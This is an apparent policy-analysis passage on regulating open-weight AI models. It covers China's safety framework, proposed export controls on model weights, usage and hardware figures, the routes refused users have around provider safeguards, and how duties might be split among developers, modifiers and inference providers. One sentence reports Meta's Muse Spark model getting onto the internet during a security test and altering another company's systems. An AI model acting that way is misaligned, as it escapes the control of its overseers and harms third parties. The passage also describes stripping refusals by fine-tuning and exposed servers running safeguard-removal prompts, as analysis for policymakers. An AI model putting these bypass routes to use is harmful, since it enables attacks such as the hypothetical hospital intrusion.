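Chinese officials have recently paid more attention to these dangers. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about the abuse of open-source models in the second version of TC260's safety framework. The third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September under CAC's guidance. It warns that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that no one can update or repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because their developers set the rules alone and outsiders struggle to check them.

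The framework calls for separate safety responsibilities for developers, service providers and users. It is guidance and has no penalties of its own. It also has political aims. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary, notes that the framework lists threats to state ideology and "cognitive warfare" alongside catastrophic risks.

Testing has not caught up with the framework's goals. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said there was an urgent need for regular professional testing of safety guardrails and for backdoors in open-source components, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). TC260 has recommended clearer rules on risk disclosure, prohibited uses and security duties for open-source developers and communities, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026). It has also begun drafting rules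 on how developers release open models and how others reuse them, Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports.

### The proposed export controls on weights

The Interim Measures do not apply to publishing weights abroad, because doing so does not in itself offer generated content to the public in China. Chinese developers have also been able to publish weights abroad without an export licence. In the summer of 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met AI companies to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* pointed out that the government already had the power to limit open releases, and inferred from its inaction that officials were not worried enough to use it.

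On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Their announcement, 商务部 (2026), excludes technology already public through open-source release or academic papers, so it does not cover K3's published weights.

*技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm JT&N, lists six proposed prohibitions and 17 proposed restrictions on AI exports. The prohibitions cover certain tools for generating malicious code. Exporters would need a licence for software that helps find security vulnerabilities, if it met set criteria, and for the weights and other core technology of a large model that met any one of three conditions.

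- Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model is thought to have reached this level, and that the largest used about 2×10²⁵.
- It has at least two trillion parameters. ChinaTalk counts four such Chinese models, including K3.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety. This could include a small but popular model.

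The second condition will probably matter most. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models of five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

A developer's obligations would depend on how it reaches foreign users. 谢 and 黄 (2026) report the ministry's explanation in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, written for the state news agency Xinhua.

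| How a restricted model would reach foreign users | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or lightweight on-device version | Outside the controls on large models |
| Running the model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Publishing the weights openly | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Giving the weights to a foreign company to run | Export, normally needing an ordinary licence |

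The last two rows seem inconsistent if the aim is to prevent misuse. A known inference provider can filter requests and ban customers, while an open release also gives the weights to people who will do neither. The ministry says it wants to encourage open source as well as prevent abuse. ChinaTalk sees protecting intellectual property as another aim, which would help explain the stricter treatment of private transfers.

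The difference could affect early access, which Fireworks may have had to K3. Moonshot would probably need an ordinary licence to give a foreign provider a future model above the threshold before its public release. Fireworks would not need one to serve the weights after publication.

Under a requirement in force since 16 October, exporters must register before transferring ownership of the listed technologies abroad or licensing them for use there. JT&N says this includes licensing model weights. It is less clear whether publishing weights openly counts. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. But Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary from late November, describes the scope as unsettled. Consultation on the catalogue closed on 15 November, and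 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still treated it as a proposal on 3 December.

Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their Hy4 and K3.1 Pro models, and that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen without publishing the weights. The proposed ban may not explain Alibaba's decision, since the company had already kept a leading model closed earlier in the year, apparently for business reasons.

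DeepSeek has gone further and published a policy on when it may withhold weights. The policy sets three risk levels in each of four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Коммерсантъ's *DeepSeek ограничит выпуск ИИ-моделей с открытым кодом*. If a model is at or beyond the frontier in one of these areas, DeepSeek may withhold its weights unless an internal analysis documents a margin of safety. The company says its limits are based mainly on expert judgement, and it still decides whether to publish.

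## How much use of open-weight models could duties on inference providers reach?

Nobody has measured what share of open-weight use passes through commercial inference providers. The available figures suggest that providers generate most of the text from the largest open-weight models, while small models run on many machines without going through a provider. Duties on providers would therefore cover use of Kimi K3 much better than use of a model that fits on a laptop, and the laptop model is capable enough for some kinds of harmful use.

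### What the usage figures count

The most detailed data come from OpenRouter. *State of AI* (2026) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic and found substantial use of open-weight models, much of it for coding and creative role-play. NeuronFeed's *Open-weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, which reports on a Mozilla study, puts the open-weight share at about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025 and more than half in 2026. The investor Tomasz Tunguz calculated a share of 69.1% from a mid-2026 snapshot of the models OpenRouter names.

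These figures compare open models with closed ones. They can't be used to estimate how much open-weight use is private, because every request on a router goes to a commercial provider. OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) estimates that it handles 1–2% of the world's tokens and leans towards open models. If that rough estimate is right, open-weight traffic on OpenRouter is only about 1% of all AI use. The figures also leave out customers who buy directly from Fireworks or Moonshot, and companies that route requests behind their own firewalls. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, treats such private routing as a separate business from token marketplaces.

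Token counts are also a poor guide to harm. A coding agent can use more tokens in an afternoon than a fraudster needs for a month of scam messages. Dataconomy reports that programming grew from 11% to over half of OpenRouter's tokens during 2025, and that free promotions inflated the figures for one Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5.

Download counts, by contrast, include private users but don't show what those users do. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the platform, according to *The Open-Weight Advantage*. A single download may serve a million customers or sit unused. The counts can also include repeated downloads of the same file by automated systems, and they miss copies that people share directly.

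The only large survey of privately run models covers those exposed to the internet. For *Silent Brothers*, researchers at the security company SentinelLABS worked with Censys, which scans the internet, to find machines running Ollama, a popular program for using models on one's own hardware. They found 175,108 machines in 130 countries over 293 days. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, so the scan missed everyone who kept that setting, as well as everyone using other software. It also could not measure how much text the machines produced. More than a third of the machines appeared only once, and about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity.

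If each of those 23,000 machines wrote 20 tokens a second nonstop for a year, they would produce about 15 trillion tokens. Producing 100 trillion tokens, the size of the OpenRouter sample, in a year would take about 160,000 such machines running day and night, or nearly four million running for an hour a day. Home users are therefore unlikely to produce as much as commercial providers, even if there are millions of them. The output of companies that run models on their own servers is harder to estimate, because one server can answer many requests at once. Commercial providers, including developers selling access to their own models, probably generate most open-weight text, but this is far from certain.

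Even that share is hard to supervise if providers forward requests to third parties without the customer's knowledge. In late November OpenRouter was still checking network paths to see whether any of its providers do this. A duty on the named provider might then miss the firm that runs the model.

### The hardware needed to run a model

To run at a useful speed, a model needs its weights to fit in fast memory. The memory needed is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one, plus working memory for the text being processed. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs 500 gigabytes for its weights. Another 20% for working memory brings this to 600 gigabytes. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs eight of them.

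Hyperstack's K3 run in July cost $64 an hour for 32 H100s, or $2 per chip per hour. The table applies that price to other sizes. Rental prices differ between companies and change quickly, so the figures are useful only for comparing sizes.

| Model | Weights at four bits | With 20% added | Minimum hardware | Rental per hour | Rental per month, running constantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 1,400 GB | 1,680 GB | 21 H100s; Hyperstack used 32 | $64 for 32 | About $46,700 |
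| 1 trillion parameters | 500 GB | 600 GB | 8 H100s | $16 | About $11,700 |
| 120 billion parameters | 60 GB | 72 GB | 1 H100 | $2 | About $1,500 |
| 32 billion parameters | 16 GB | 19 GB | One gaming card with 32 GB | None, if owned | None, if owned |
| 8 billion parameters | 4 GB | 5 GB | An ordinary laptop | None, if owned | None, if owned |

The exposed Ollama machines fit this pattern. SentinelLABS found that 72% of the model files on them used four-bit formats and that the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters.

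The limit is less strict for someone willing to wait. A model has to read all of its active parameters from memory for each token it writes. K3 has about 104 billion active parameters, which take up 52 gigabytes at four bits each. A large server with two terabytes of ordinary memory, readable at perhaps 400 gigabytes a second, could in principle hold K3 and write at most about eight tokens a second without any AI processors. A million tokens would then take about a day and a half. That would be tolerable for one person asking a few questions, but far too slow for a business with customers or for a long automated attack of the kind AISI simulated.

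### How soon strong models fit on one processor

Next year, models that can run without a data centre may match those that need one today. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that models able to run on a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on a test of graduate-level science questions in December 2024, and LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% seven months later.

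Epoch AI's data end in August 2025, and the tests are mostly short questions. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

Open-weight models are closer to the frontier when models of any size are counted. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that this gap had widened slightly since October 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. The private results are probably the better guide to ability, because developers cannot train on the questions.

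These lags give a crude forecast for K3. If K3 was about four months behind the leading models when it came out in July, and models that fit on a gaming card are 6 to 12 months behind them, then a model as good as K3 at answering questions would fit on a gaming card between September 2026 and March 2027. But breaking into a network requires hundreds of correct steps in a row and keeping track of a great deal of text, and shrinking a model may damage those abilities more than its exam scores. No published test has measured how much of K3's hacking skill remains in a model of 32 billion parameters.

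### Where a refused customer can go

Suppose an inference provider filters requests well, checks identities and closes the accounts of people who misuse its service. Someone it turns away has several other options, and the cost of each depends on what the person wants to do.

| Route | Who could take it | Rough cost | What control remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another provider, at home or abroad | Anyone who can open an account | Often the same price per token | Whatever the new provider does |
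| Rented processors | Someone with technical skill, or a good coding agent | $2 an hour for a mid-sized model, $64 for K3 | The cloud company can end the rental |
| A smaller model on one's own machine | Almost anyone | Nothing on an existing laptop; under $2,500 for a gaming card | None |
| A stolen account | Someone who can steal or buy login details | The price of the details; the victim pays for use | The provider's filters still work |
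| Someone else's exposed server | Someone who can scan the internet | Nothing | None, unless the owner notices |

#### Changing provider or country

Switching providers is the easiest route because most sellers of K3 charge about the same. Users of open models already move readily, and Tunguz describes the lead among open models on OpenRouter passing from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi and then to others as customers tried each new release. Those customers wanted quality and low prices, but someone looking for a provider with weak checks could move just as easily.

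A national law can remove this option within its borders but not abroad. China's rules do little to stop a foreigner from misusing a Chinese API. Takshashila's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) argues that China releases open models partly to spread Chinese cloud services around the world. If that strategy succeeds, more foreign customers will already have an account with a provider outside American and European law.

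The supply of processors limits how many providers could operate in countries without these duties, but probably not enough to prevent open-weight models from being served there. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China about 15%, so rules in those two countries could cover most large data centres. But Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for running K3, and a modest data centre in a third country could house that many.

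#### Renting processors

Running K3 for eight hours on machines rented from Hyperstack, without an inference provider, would cost $512. A criminal group could easily afford this, but a teenager with a grudge probably could not, or would not bother, and would also have to set up the software.

Rent is only part of the expense. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, points out that open weights replace API fees with the cost of computing, engineering, maintenance and checking the results. A cheaper model can cost more overall if it produces more false leads, because a person or another program has to sort through them. Coding agents are reducing the engineering cost, as the weekend retraining of Evo 2 showed.

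#### Using a smaller model

This route is the hardest to close, and people using it for fraud and propaganda may lose very little quality. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) studied past campaigns, including disinformation around the Brexit referendum and a business email scam. Puri, of the research organisation RAND, split each campaign into the text, images and audio it would need and measured how much computing open models used to generate them. Ten V100s, NVIDIA chips introduced in 2017, would provide more computing than the highest estimate for any of the campaigns. Puri found that the ten chips would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

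The simulation measured computing and assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters write well enough to do the job. Puri acknowledges that this assumption is not fully proven but supports it in part with an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter model was more politically persuasive than a human control group.

Limiting access to computing would not help much here. In Puri's comparison, ordinary commercial and scientific tasks, such as transcribing customers' calls and predicting protein structures, used more computing than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop those campaigns would also stop the legitimate tasks.

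#### Stolen accounts and exposed servers

An attacker with a stolen account can get past an identity check, but the provider's filters still screen the requests, and a sudden change in how the account is used is a useful warning. Provider duties are therefore more useful against this route than against any other in the table.

Exposed servers have no such protection. According to SentinelLABS, an attacker can use them for free while the owner pays for the electricity. About 48% of the machines advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or use other software. At least 201 used standard instructions meant to remove a model's safeguards. Depending on the method, SentinelLABS could not identify the network type of 16% to 19% of the machines, so the authorities would often not know whom to contact. These servers mostly run small models, which makes them more useful for spam than for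 a difficult intrusion.

### Does restriction reduce the risk or move it?

Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative may displace risk instead of reducing it, because demand moves to unofficial tools, foreign providers and smuggled hardware, where nobody can audit use. Gomes compares this policy with two others. Adding monitored and subsidised cloud access to the restrictions keeps more use in view, though people who specifically want to avoid oversight still leave. Gomes prefers the third policy, which keeps weights open and relies on the hardware controls described earlier.

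Gomes offers suggestive but indirect evidence. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of NVIDIA chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that a ban creates a black market, but not how much demand the ban suppressed. Gomes also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Those employees had moved from approved software to public services, the kind of service that provider duties would cover.

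Lawfare describes a more recent case, in which the US Commerce Department banned Anthropic's Fable 5 and then reversed the decision. Afterwards the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". Customers who worry about losing access have good reason to want their own copy of a model, and heavy-handed rules on inference providers could also push them to get one. Palantir's advice doesn't show that customers switched, however. Such customers are legitimate buyers, so the public would lose little protection if they moved their harmless traffic from inference providers to private servers.

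Lee Alexander's 2026 article *The efficiency shock in AI governance* argues, according to Ansari's summary, that control over computing hardware no longer works as it did because capable open-weight models have become so efficient that users do not have to go through a few cloud companies. Ansari similarly finds that cloud platforms and marketplaces can enforce more of the 20 mechanisms in his survey than any other kind of authority can, but have no such power over a model running on the user's own machine.

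Filters at inference providers can prevent some harm even though people can run open-weight models themselves, because most people who cause harm are not determined, skilled or rich. Having to rent chips, install software and choose a model stops some would-be attackers and slows others. The obstacle is greater for more capable models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) expected the most capable systems to remain in data centres because of their size, even as weaker ones moved onto phones and laptops. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* adds that large amounts of computing remain valuable as methods become more efficient, because whoever has the most chips can use those methods too. *The Epoch Brief* reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them, which would push up the cost of running a large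 model privately.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a harm depends on a model's absolute ability or on its ability relative to other models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction for controls on computing. Each year it becomes cheaper to reach a fixed level of ability, so controls on that level weaken, while the strongest models still need resources that few organisations have. Writing a convincing scam email takes a fixed level of ability, and models on ordinary laptops may already have reached it. Help with making a known toxin might be another example, because the toxin does not become harder to make as models improve. Hacking depends more on relative ability, because defenders with the best models have the head start that AISI described. Duties on inference providers are therefore likely to be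 most useful against attacks that need a model close to the strongest available, and they delay the rest.

How much time they buy depends on the misuser:

- An unskilled person acting on impulse is the one most likely to give up after a refusal, especially if other providers refuse too.
- A fraud gang can switch to a small model and lose little.
- A skilled criminal group would probably rent processors or steal accounts, and the extra hundreds or thousands of dollars would matter only if it ran many long attacks.
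- A government can buy its own hardware, so duties on providers would barely affect it.

Neither side has the data to show how many harmful users fall into each group. Comparing traffic before and after a large provider introduced identity checks would help. If its K3 traffic fell while competitors' rose by the same amount, the checks would have shifted use to those competitors. If total traffic fell, some people would have given up, and the provider could then see whether the accounts that left had triggered more alarms than those that stayed. OpenRouter is well placed to run this study because it can see customers move between providers, though not when they leave for private hardware.

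Investigations of real attacks would be stronger evidence because they concern people who caused harm. Police and security companies could record whether the attacker used an ordinary account, a stolen one, rented chips or a private machine, and whether a provider had refused them earlier. If most attackers used ordinary accounts, provider duties could stop many attacks. Repeated cases involving private machines would support Gomes and Alexander.

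AISI or CAISI could also repeat their hacking tests on the best model that fits on one gaming graphics card, with its refusals removed. If that model trailed K3 by years, duties on providers would cover the most dangerous hacking tools for some time. If it trailed by only a few months, attackers could soon run models as capable as K3 at home, where those duties wouldn't apply.

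## Should the main duty fall on the developer, the inference provider or the modifier?

Suppose a developer tests a new model, trains it to refuse requests for help with hacking, and publishes the weights. A modifier removes the refusals with a little fine-tuning and uploads the result to a repository. An inference provider offers the altered model, and a customer uses it to break into a hospital's network and shut down its systems. In the United States and the EU, only the customer has clearly broken the law.

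Four principles help decide who else should have had a duty to prevent the attack: who could have prevented it, how much that would have cost, who profited, and who was at fault. Here they support different answers. The inference provider had the last chance to stop the attack, the modifier was more at fault than anyone except the customer, and the developer made the only irreversible decision, which was to release the weights.

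### The developer, before release

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. In a statement published by Anthropic on 27 July 2026, he argued that open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones because safeguards and monitoring are hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw the weights. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological attacks and alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers and users intend. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei opposes a ban on American firms using Chinese open models, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

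Anthropic later gave members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. The framework behind the bill would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to order the block.

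Amodei added on 30 November that government bodies or licensed outside firms would run the tests, and that companies that complied would still be liable for harm under ordinary law, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic. Testing itself has wider support, though. OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory evaluations before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

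In the hospital case, this approach would hold the developer responsible if it skipped the tests, tested the model only with its refusals in place, or published it despite a bad result. If the developer tested the model properly and the model passed, the developer would have met its duty, and testing rules alone would impose no duty on anyone else. Even a bad result might not have stopped the release under Anthropic's draft, because an attack on one hospital would probably fall below both of the draft's thresholds.

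MacCarthy also puts the duty on developers and argues that publishing the weights is a separate business decision that should not change that duty. He gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing that version less rigorously.

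Critics say that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can do this to closed models too, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their outputs. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from both Meta's open Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. But only the developer of a closed model can see the fine-tuning job, close the account or withdraw the model. Safeguards on open models are still worth building because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, many users lack the skill or motive to remove them, though safeguards would not have stopped the modifier in the hospital case.

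MacCarthy would also ban models that fail their assessments and enforce the ban through repositories and cloud companies. Those firms would therefore need duties of their own, at least for banned models.

#### Would testing discourage open releases?

Supporters of open models fear that duties on developers would discourage them from publishing their models. Some developers already hold back. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the best closed models, and that Meta cited safety concerns in suggesting it might withhold its most capable models. No law required either decision, and commercial motives may have contributed. Meta's plans for Muse Spark 1.2 suggest that its caution has limits.

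The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued, in comments reproduced by Willison (2024), that nobody can ensure a general-purpose tool is never used for harm, so if its creators were liable, only big businesses with large legal teams could build one. Amodei replies that size thresholds protect small firms. In an exchange on X, he said that testing the leading models more strictly than those behind them would help challengers, including open-weight developers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls thresholds the right structure in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), but says AI companies should not set them alone.

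Amodei's July statement exempts less capable models, but the framework behind Anthropic's draft also exempts developers with low revenue and research spending. A company could fall below those financial limits and still publish a model capable enough for the hospital attack. An exemption based on capability alone would protect most small developers without leaving that gap.

Tests before release also cannot cover the tools that people later connect to a model. An essay in Fortune (2026) therefore recommends continuous evaluation in real use. For an open-weight model, this requires information from the firms that run it.

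Anthropic has a commercial interest, since it sells closed models that compete with open ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. Anthropic could also bear the costs of mandatory testing more easily than a small team could.

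### The user, with publication left free

Another view is that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and leave developers free to publish. The investment firm a16z compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer, but lawmakers do not create a separate legal regime for making hammers. The firm adds that rules on model development would burden small companies without changing whether a criminal is liable for fraud.

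Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July, makes the technology industry's broader case for open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories. The letter admits that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. It still opposes prohibition, and argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outside researchers can find flaws in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" but does not say which party should provide them.

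In the hospital case, a16z's approach would hold only the customer responsible for the attack. Howard's version would also regulate the use of AI in sensitive areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure. That could make a hospital's own AI tools safer, but it would not affect a criminal using a different model to attack the hospital from outside.

Punishment prevents harm only if attackers expect to be caught, and a customer who paid through a false account with a provider that keeps no logs might not be caught. The hospital's patients would also need protection before the attack, not just a prosecution afterwards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) accepts openness where society can manage the risks, but warns that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety if no one can monitor and respond to misuse.

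The letter's claim about defenders has some support. Mishcon de Reya points out that in the Hugging Face break-in, the attacking models ran with reduced safeguards while the defenders' commercial tools kept theirs. Amodei doubts that wide access generally favours defenders. He fears that future models might help someone weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. The letter and Amodei may both be right, since one example concerns a cyberattack and the other a biological weapon.

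Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules on use can be as burdensome as rules on models, and often more so, because compliance costs discourage businesses from adopting AI. The hammer comparison is also weak for inference providers. Unlike a toolmaker, who loses contact with a hammer after selling it, an inference provider runs the model each time a customer sends a request.

Many signatories would benefit from lighter regulation, including the inference providers Fireworks AI, Together AI, Baseten and Groq, and the chipmakers NVIDIA and AMD. According to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*, the companies with the most to gain from a crackdown were the closed-model leaders OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, none of which signed at first. OpenAI and Google joined within days. OpenAI's signature is consistent with its request for mandatory evaluations,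 because the letter opposes bans and premature restrictions but not testing.

### Each party for what it controls

In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert makes developers responsible for testing and release decisions, repositories for showing where files came from and checking their integrity, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. He rejects the idea that only the decision to publish matters. He compares this division of responsibility with road safety, where carmakers certify that their vehicles meet government standards, drivers pass a test, and bars need licences that they can lose. In many American states, a bar can also be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

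He would let the government block a release only if clear evidence showed that publishing the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other tools already do, and that blocking it would reduce that danger instead of moving access elsewhere. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous, but he expected such a model eventually.

Buytaert's list omits the modifier and the inference provider, the two parties between the developer and the customer in the hospital case, but his principle covers both. The modifier controlled the removal of the refusals, and the provider controlled whether to offer the altered model and with what filters. The comparison with bars fits the provider especially well, because the provider deals with the customer directly and may see signs of trouble. By that standard, the provider would be at fault for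 ignoring repeated alarms about an account, but not for failing to guess the plans of a customer who showed no such signs.

Gomes also assigns threats to the parties best placed to address them, but he includes deployers and hosts. He points to product liability for firms that deploy modified models and to platform liability for services that host models without hardware proof of what software is running.

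Shared duties can let each party blame another. In the hospital case, the developer could blame the modifier for changing the model, the modifier could blame the provider for choosing to sell it, and the provider could say that it relied on the developer's tests. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) warned in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* of responsibility "falling through the cracks" in this way. Their report followed a workshop that tried to divide 15 safety measures among developers, modifiers, hosting services and application developers. For several measures, participants could not settle every party's role and marked the question for further study.

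The best way to keep one party's failure from excusing another's is to give each party a specific task. Under a general duty to take reasonable care, the parties can argue about who should have acted. A duty on providers to test any modified model before selling access to it avoids that argument, because a provider either ran the test or didn't. The law can also name a substitute when the responsible party is out of reach, as EU product liability law does by holding importers liable for foreign manufacturers' products.

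Buytaert says he is firmly in favour of open weights, and he co-founded Acquia, whose business depends on open-source software. Under his approach, most developers would not have a release blocked but would still have to test, so it would require more of the industry than the letter does.

### The modifier

The modifier is the most obvious party to blame after the customer, but one of the hardest to regulate. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines duties on "downstream developers", a broad group that includes anyone who fine-tunes another organisation's model. A direct duty would let a regulator act against the person who created the danger. Without one, a modifier can undo whatever the law required of the original developer.

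However, modifiers are numerous and range from students to multinational companies. Hugging Face already hosted more than 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Some modifiers weaken safeguards without realising it. Small firms might leave the market because of compliance costs, or ignore the rules because they expect no enforcement. Williams and colleagues also found that verifiable cases of modified models causing concrete harm were "surprisingly scarce" in 2025, possibly because investigators rarely establish which model an attacker used.

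Williams and colleagues recommend starting with the original developers, who should consider likely modifications when they assess risk. At first, modifiers would be covered only by voluntary guidance. If harms continued, a narrow law could apply to people who intentionally or knowingly make significant changes to a regulated model's safeguards. These modifiers would have to register and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that they had taken effective measures to reduce it. Williams and colleagues concede that many of the possible duties on original developers would be impractical for open models, which weakens the first step for the models that people can modify most freely.

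This narrower rule would cover the modifier in the hospital case, who removed the refusals deliberately. Authorities might still know the modifier only by a repository username. The repository's operator can remove the file, but other people may already have copied it. The duty would work better against companies that sell modified models under their own names, since they have customers, bank accounts and reputations to lose.

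A complete ban on removing refusals would also affect legitimate work. Mishcon de Reya says that commercial AI services regularly refuse authorised security testing, and that running open-weight models locally is currently the only reliable way to do some of it. A modifier who prepares a model for that purpose and restricts access to it acts very differently from one who publishes it for anyone to use. The rule Williams and colleagues suggest allows for this difference, since keeping a modified model in a restricted environment would count as reducing the risk.

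Modifiers' commercial interests vary more than those of developers or inference providers. Many modifiers publish models for free, so a fine based on revenue would have little effect on them, while a company that sells customised models could lose a whole line of business.

### The inference provider as gatekeeper

Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious payments, because money launderers need banks and banks can see the transactions. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who study AI policy, have proposed similar identity checks for cloud companies whose customers train advanced AI. Ansari argues that the same reasoning applies to inference, because the companies that rent out training clusters also serve requests. That argument is the basis for treating an inference provider as a gatekeeper, a firm with a duty to refuse service to wrongdoers, though Ansari does not claim that providers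 should bear the main duty.

For the hospital attack, the gatekeeper approach would hold the provider responsible for up to three omissions. It did not test the altered model before selling access, filter the requests or investigate the customer's account. The first omission would have been the easiest to avoid, because the provider needs to test each model only once. A sharp fall in refusals compared with the original would have shown that someone had weakened the safeguards.

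Offering the altered model also made it available to people who could not have produced it. Most customers could not fine-tune a large model or rent the hardware to run it, but anyone with an account can send a request to a hosted one. A provider that sells a model without refusals and adds no filter therefore reduces the skill needed for an attack, even if the weights were already public.

Filtering is less certain to work against hacking, but identity checks could help a provider tell attackers from defenders. Mishcon de Reya suggests "tiered access with real accountability attached", under which a verified security company, but not an anonymous customer, might use a model that refuses fewer requests.

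#### Large firms and small ones

Gatekeeper duties would favour large providers, which can spread the cost of reviewers and compliance staff over more customers. Shared filters and standard tests would reduce this advantage, but providers would still need staff to review alarms. Exempting small providers works less well than exempting small developers. A small developer usually trains a weaker model, but a small provider can download the strongest open-weight model available and rent the processors to run it. Customers turned away by larger providers could then easily switch to an exempt one.

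It would make more sense to base the duties on what the model can do. A provider serving only weak models would have few obligations, and a provider of any size serving a model that can carry out long attacks would have more. Some small firms would then stop offering the most capable models, which would reduce competition, but this would do less harm than applying the same duties to every provider of every model.

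Monitoring also affects every customer's privacy. Goemans and colleagues report that critics consider identity checks by cloud companies incompatible with privacy rules. Privacy is already a selling point. Vercel's *Kimi K3 and Kimi K3 Fast with ZDR and US-based providers* advertises access to K3 through American providers, including Baseten and Fireworks, with zero data retention available. A provider that retained no data would have little evidence to hand over after the hospital attack.

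Inference providers have a commercial reason to resist these duties, which would raise the price of every request or reduce their profit. The largest providers might come to prefer rules that drive out smaller competitors, and closed-model companies would benefit if open models became more expensive to use.

### Applying the four principles

| Party | Could it have prevented the attack? | Cost of prevention | Profit | Fault |
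|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Only by withholding the weights or making the model less capable | High, because legitimate users would lose too | Varies; may sell its own service or take licence fees | Low if it tested the model with refusals removed |
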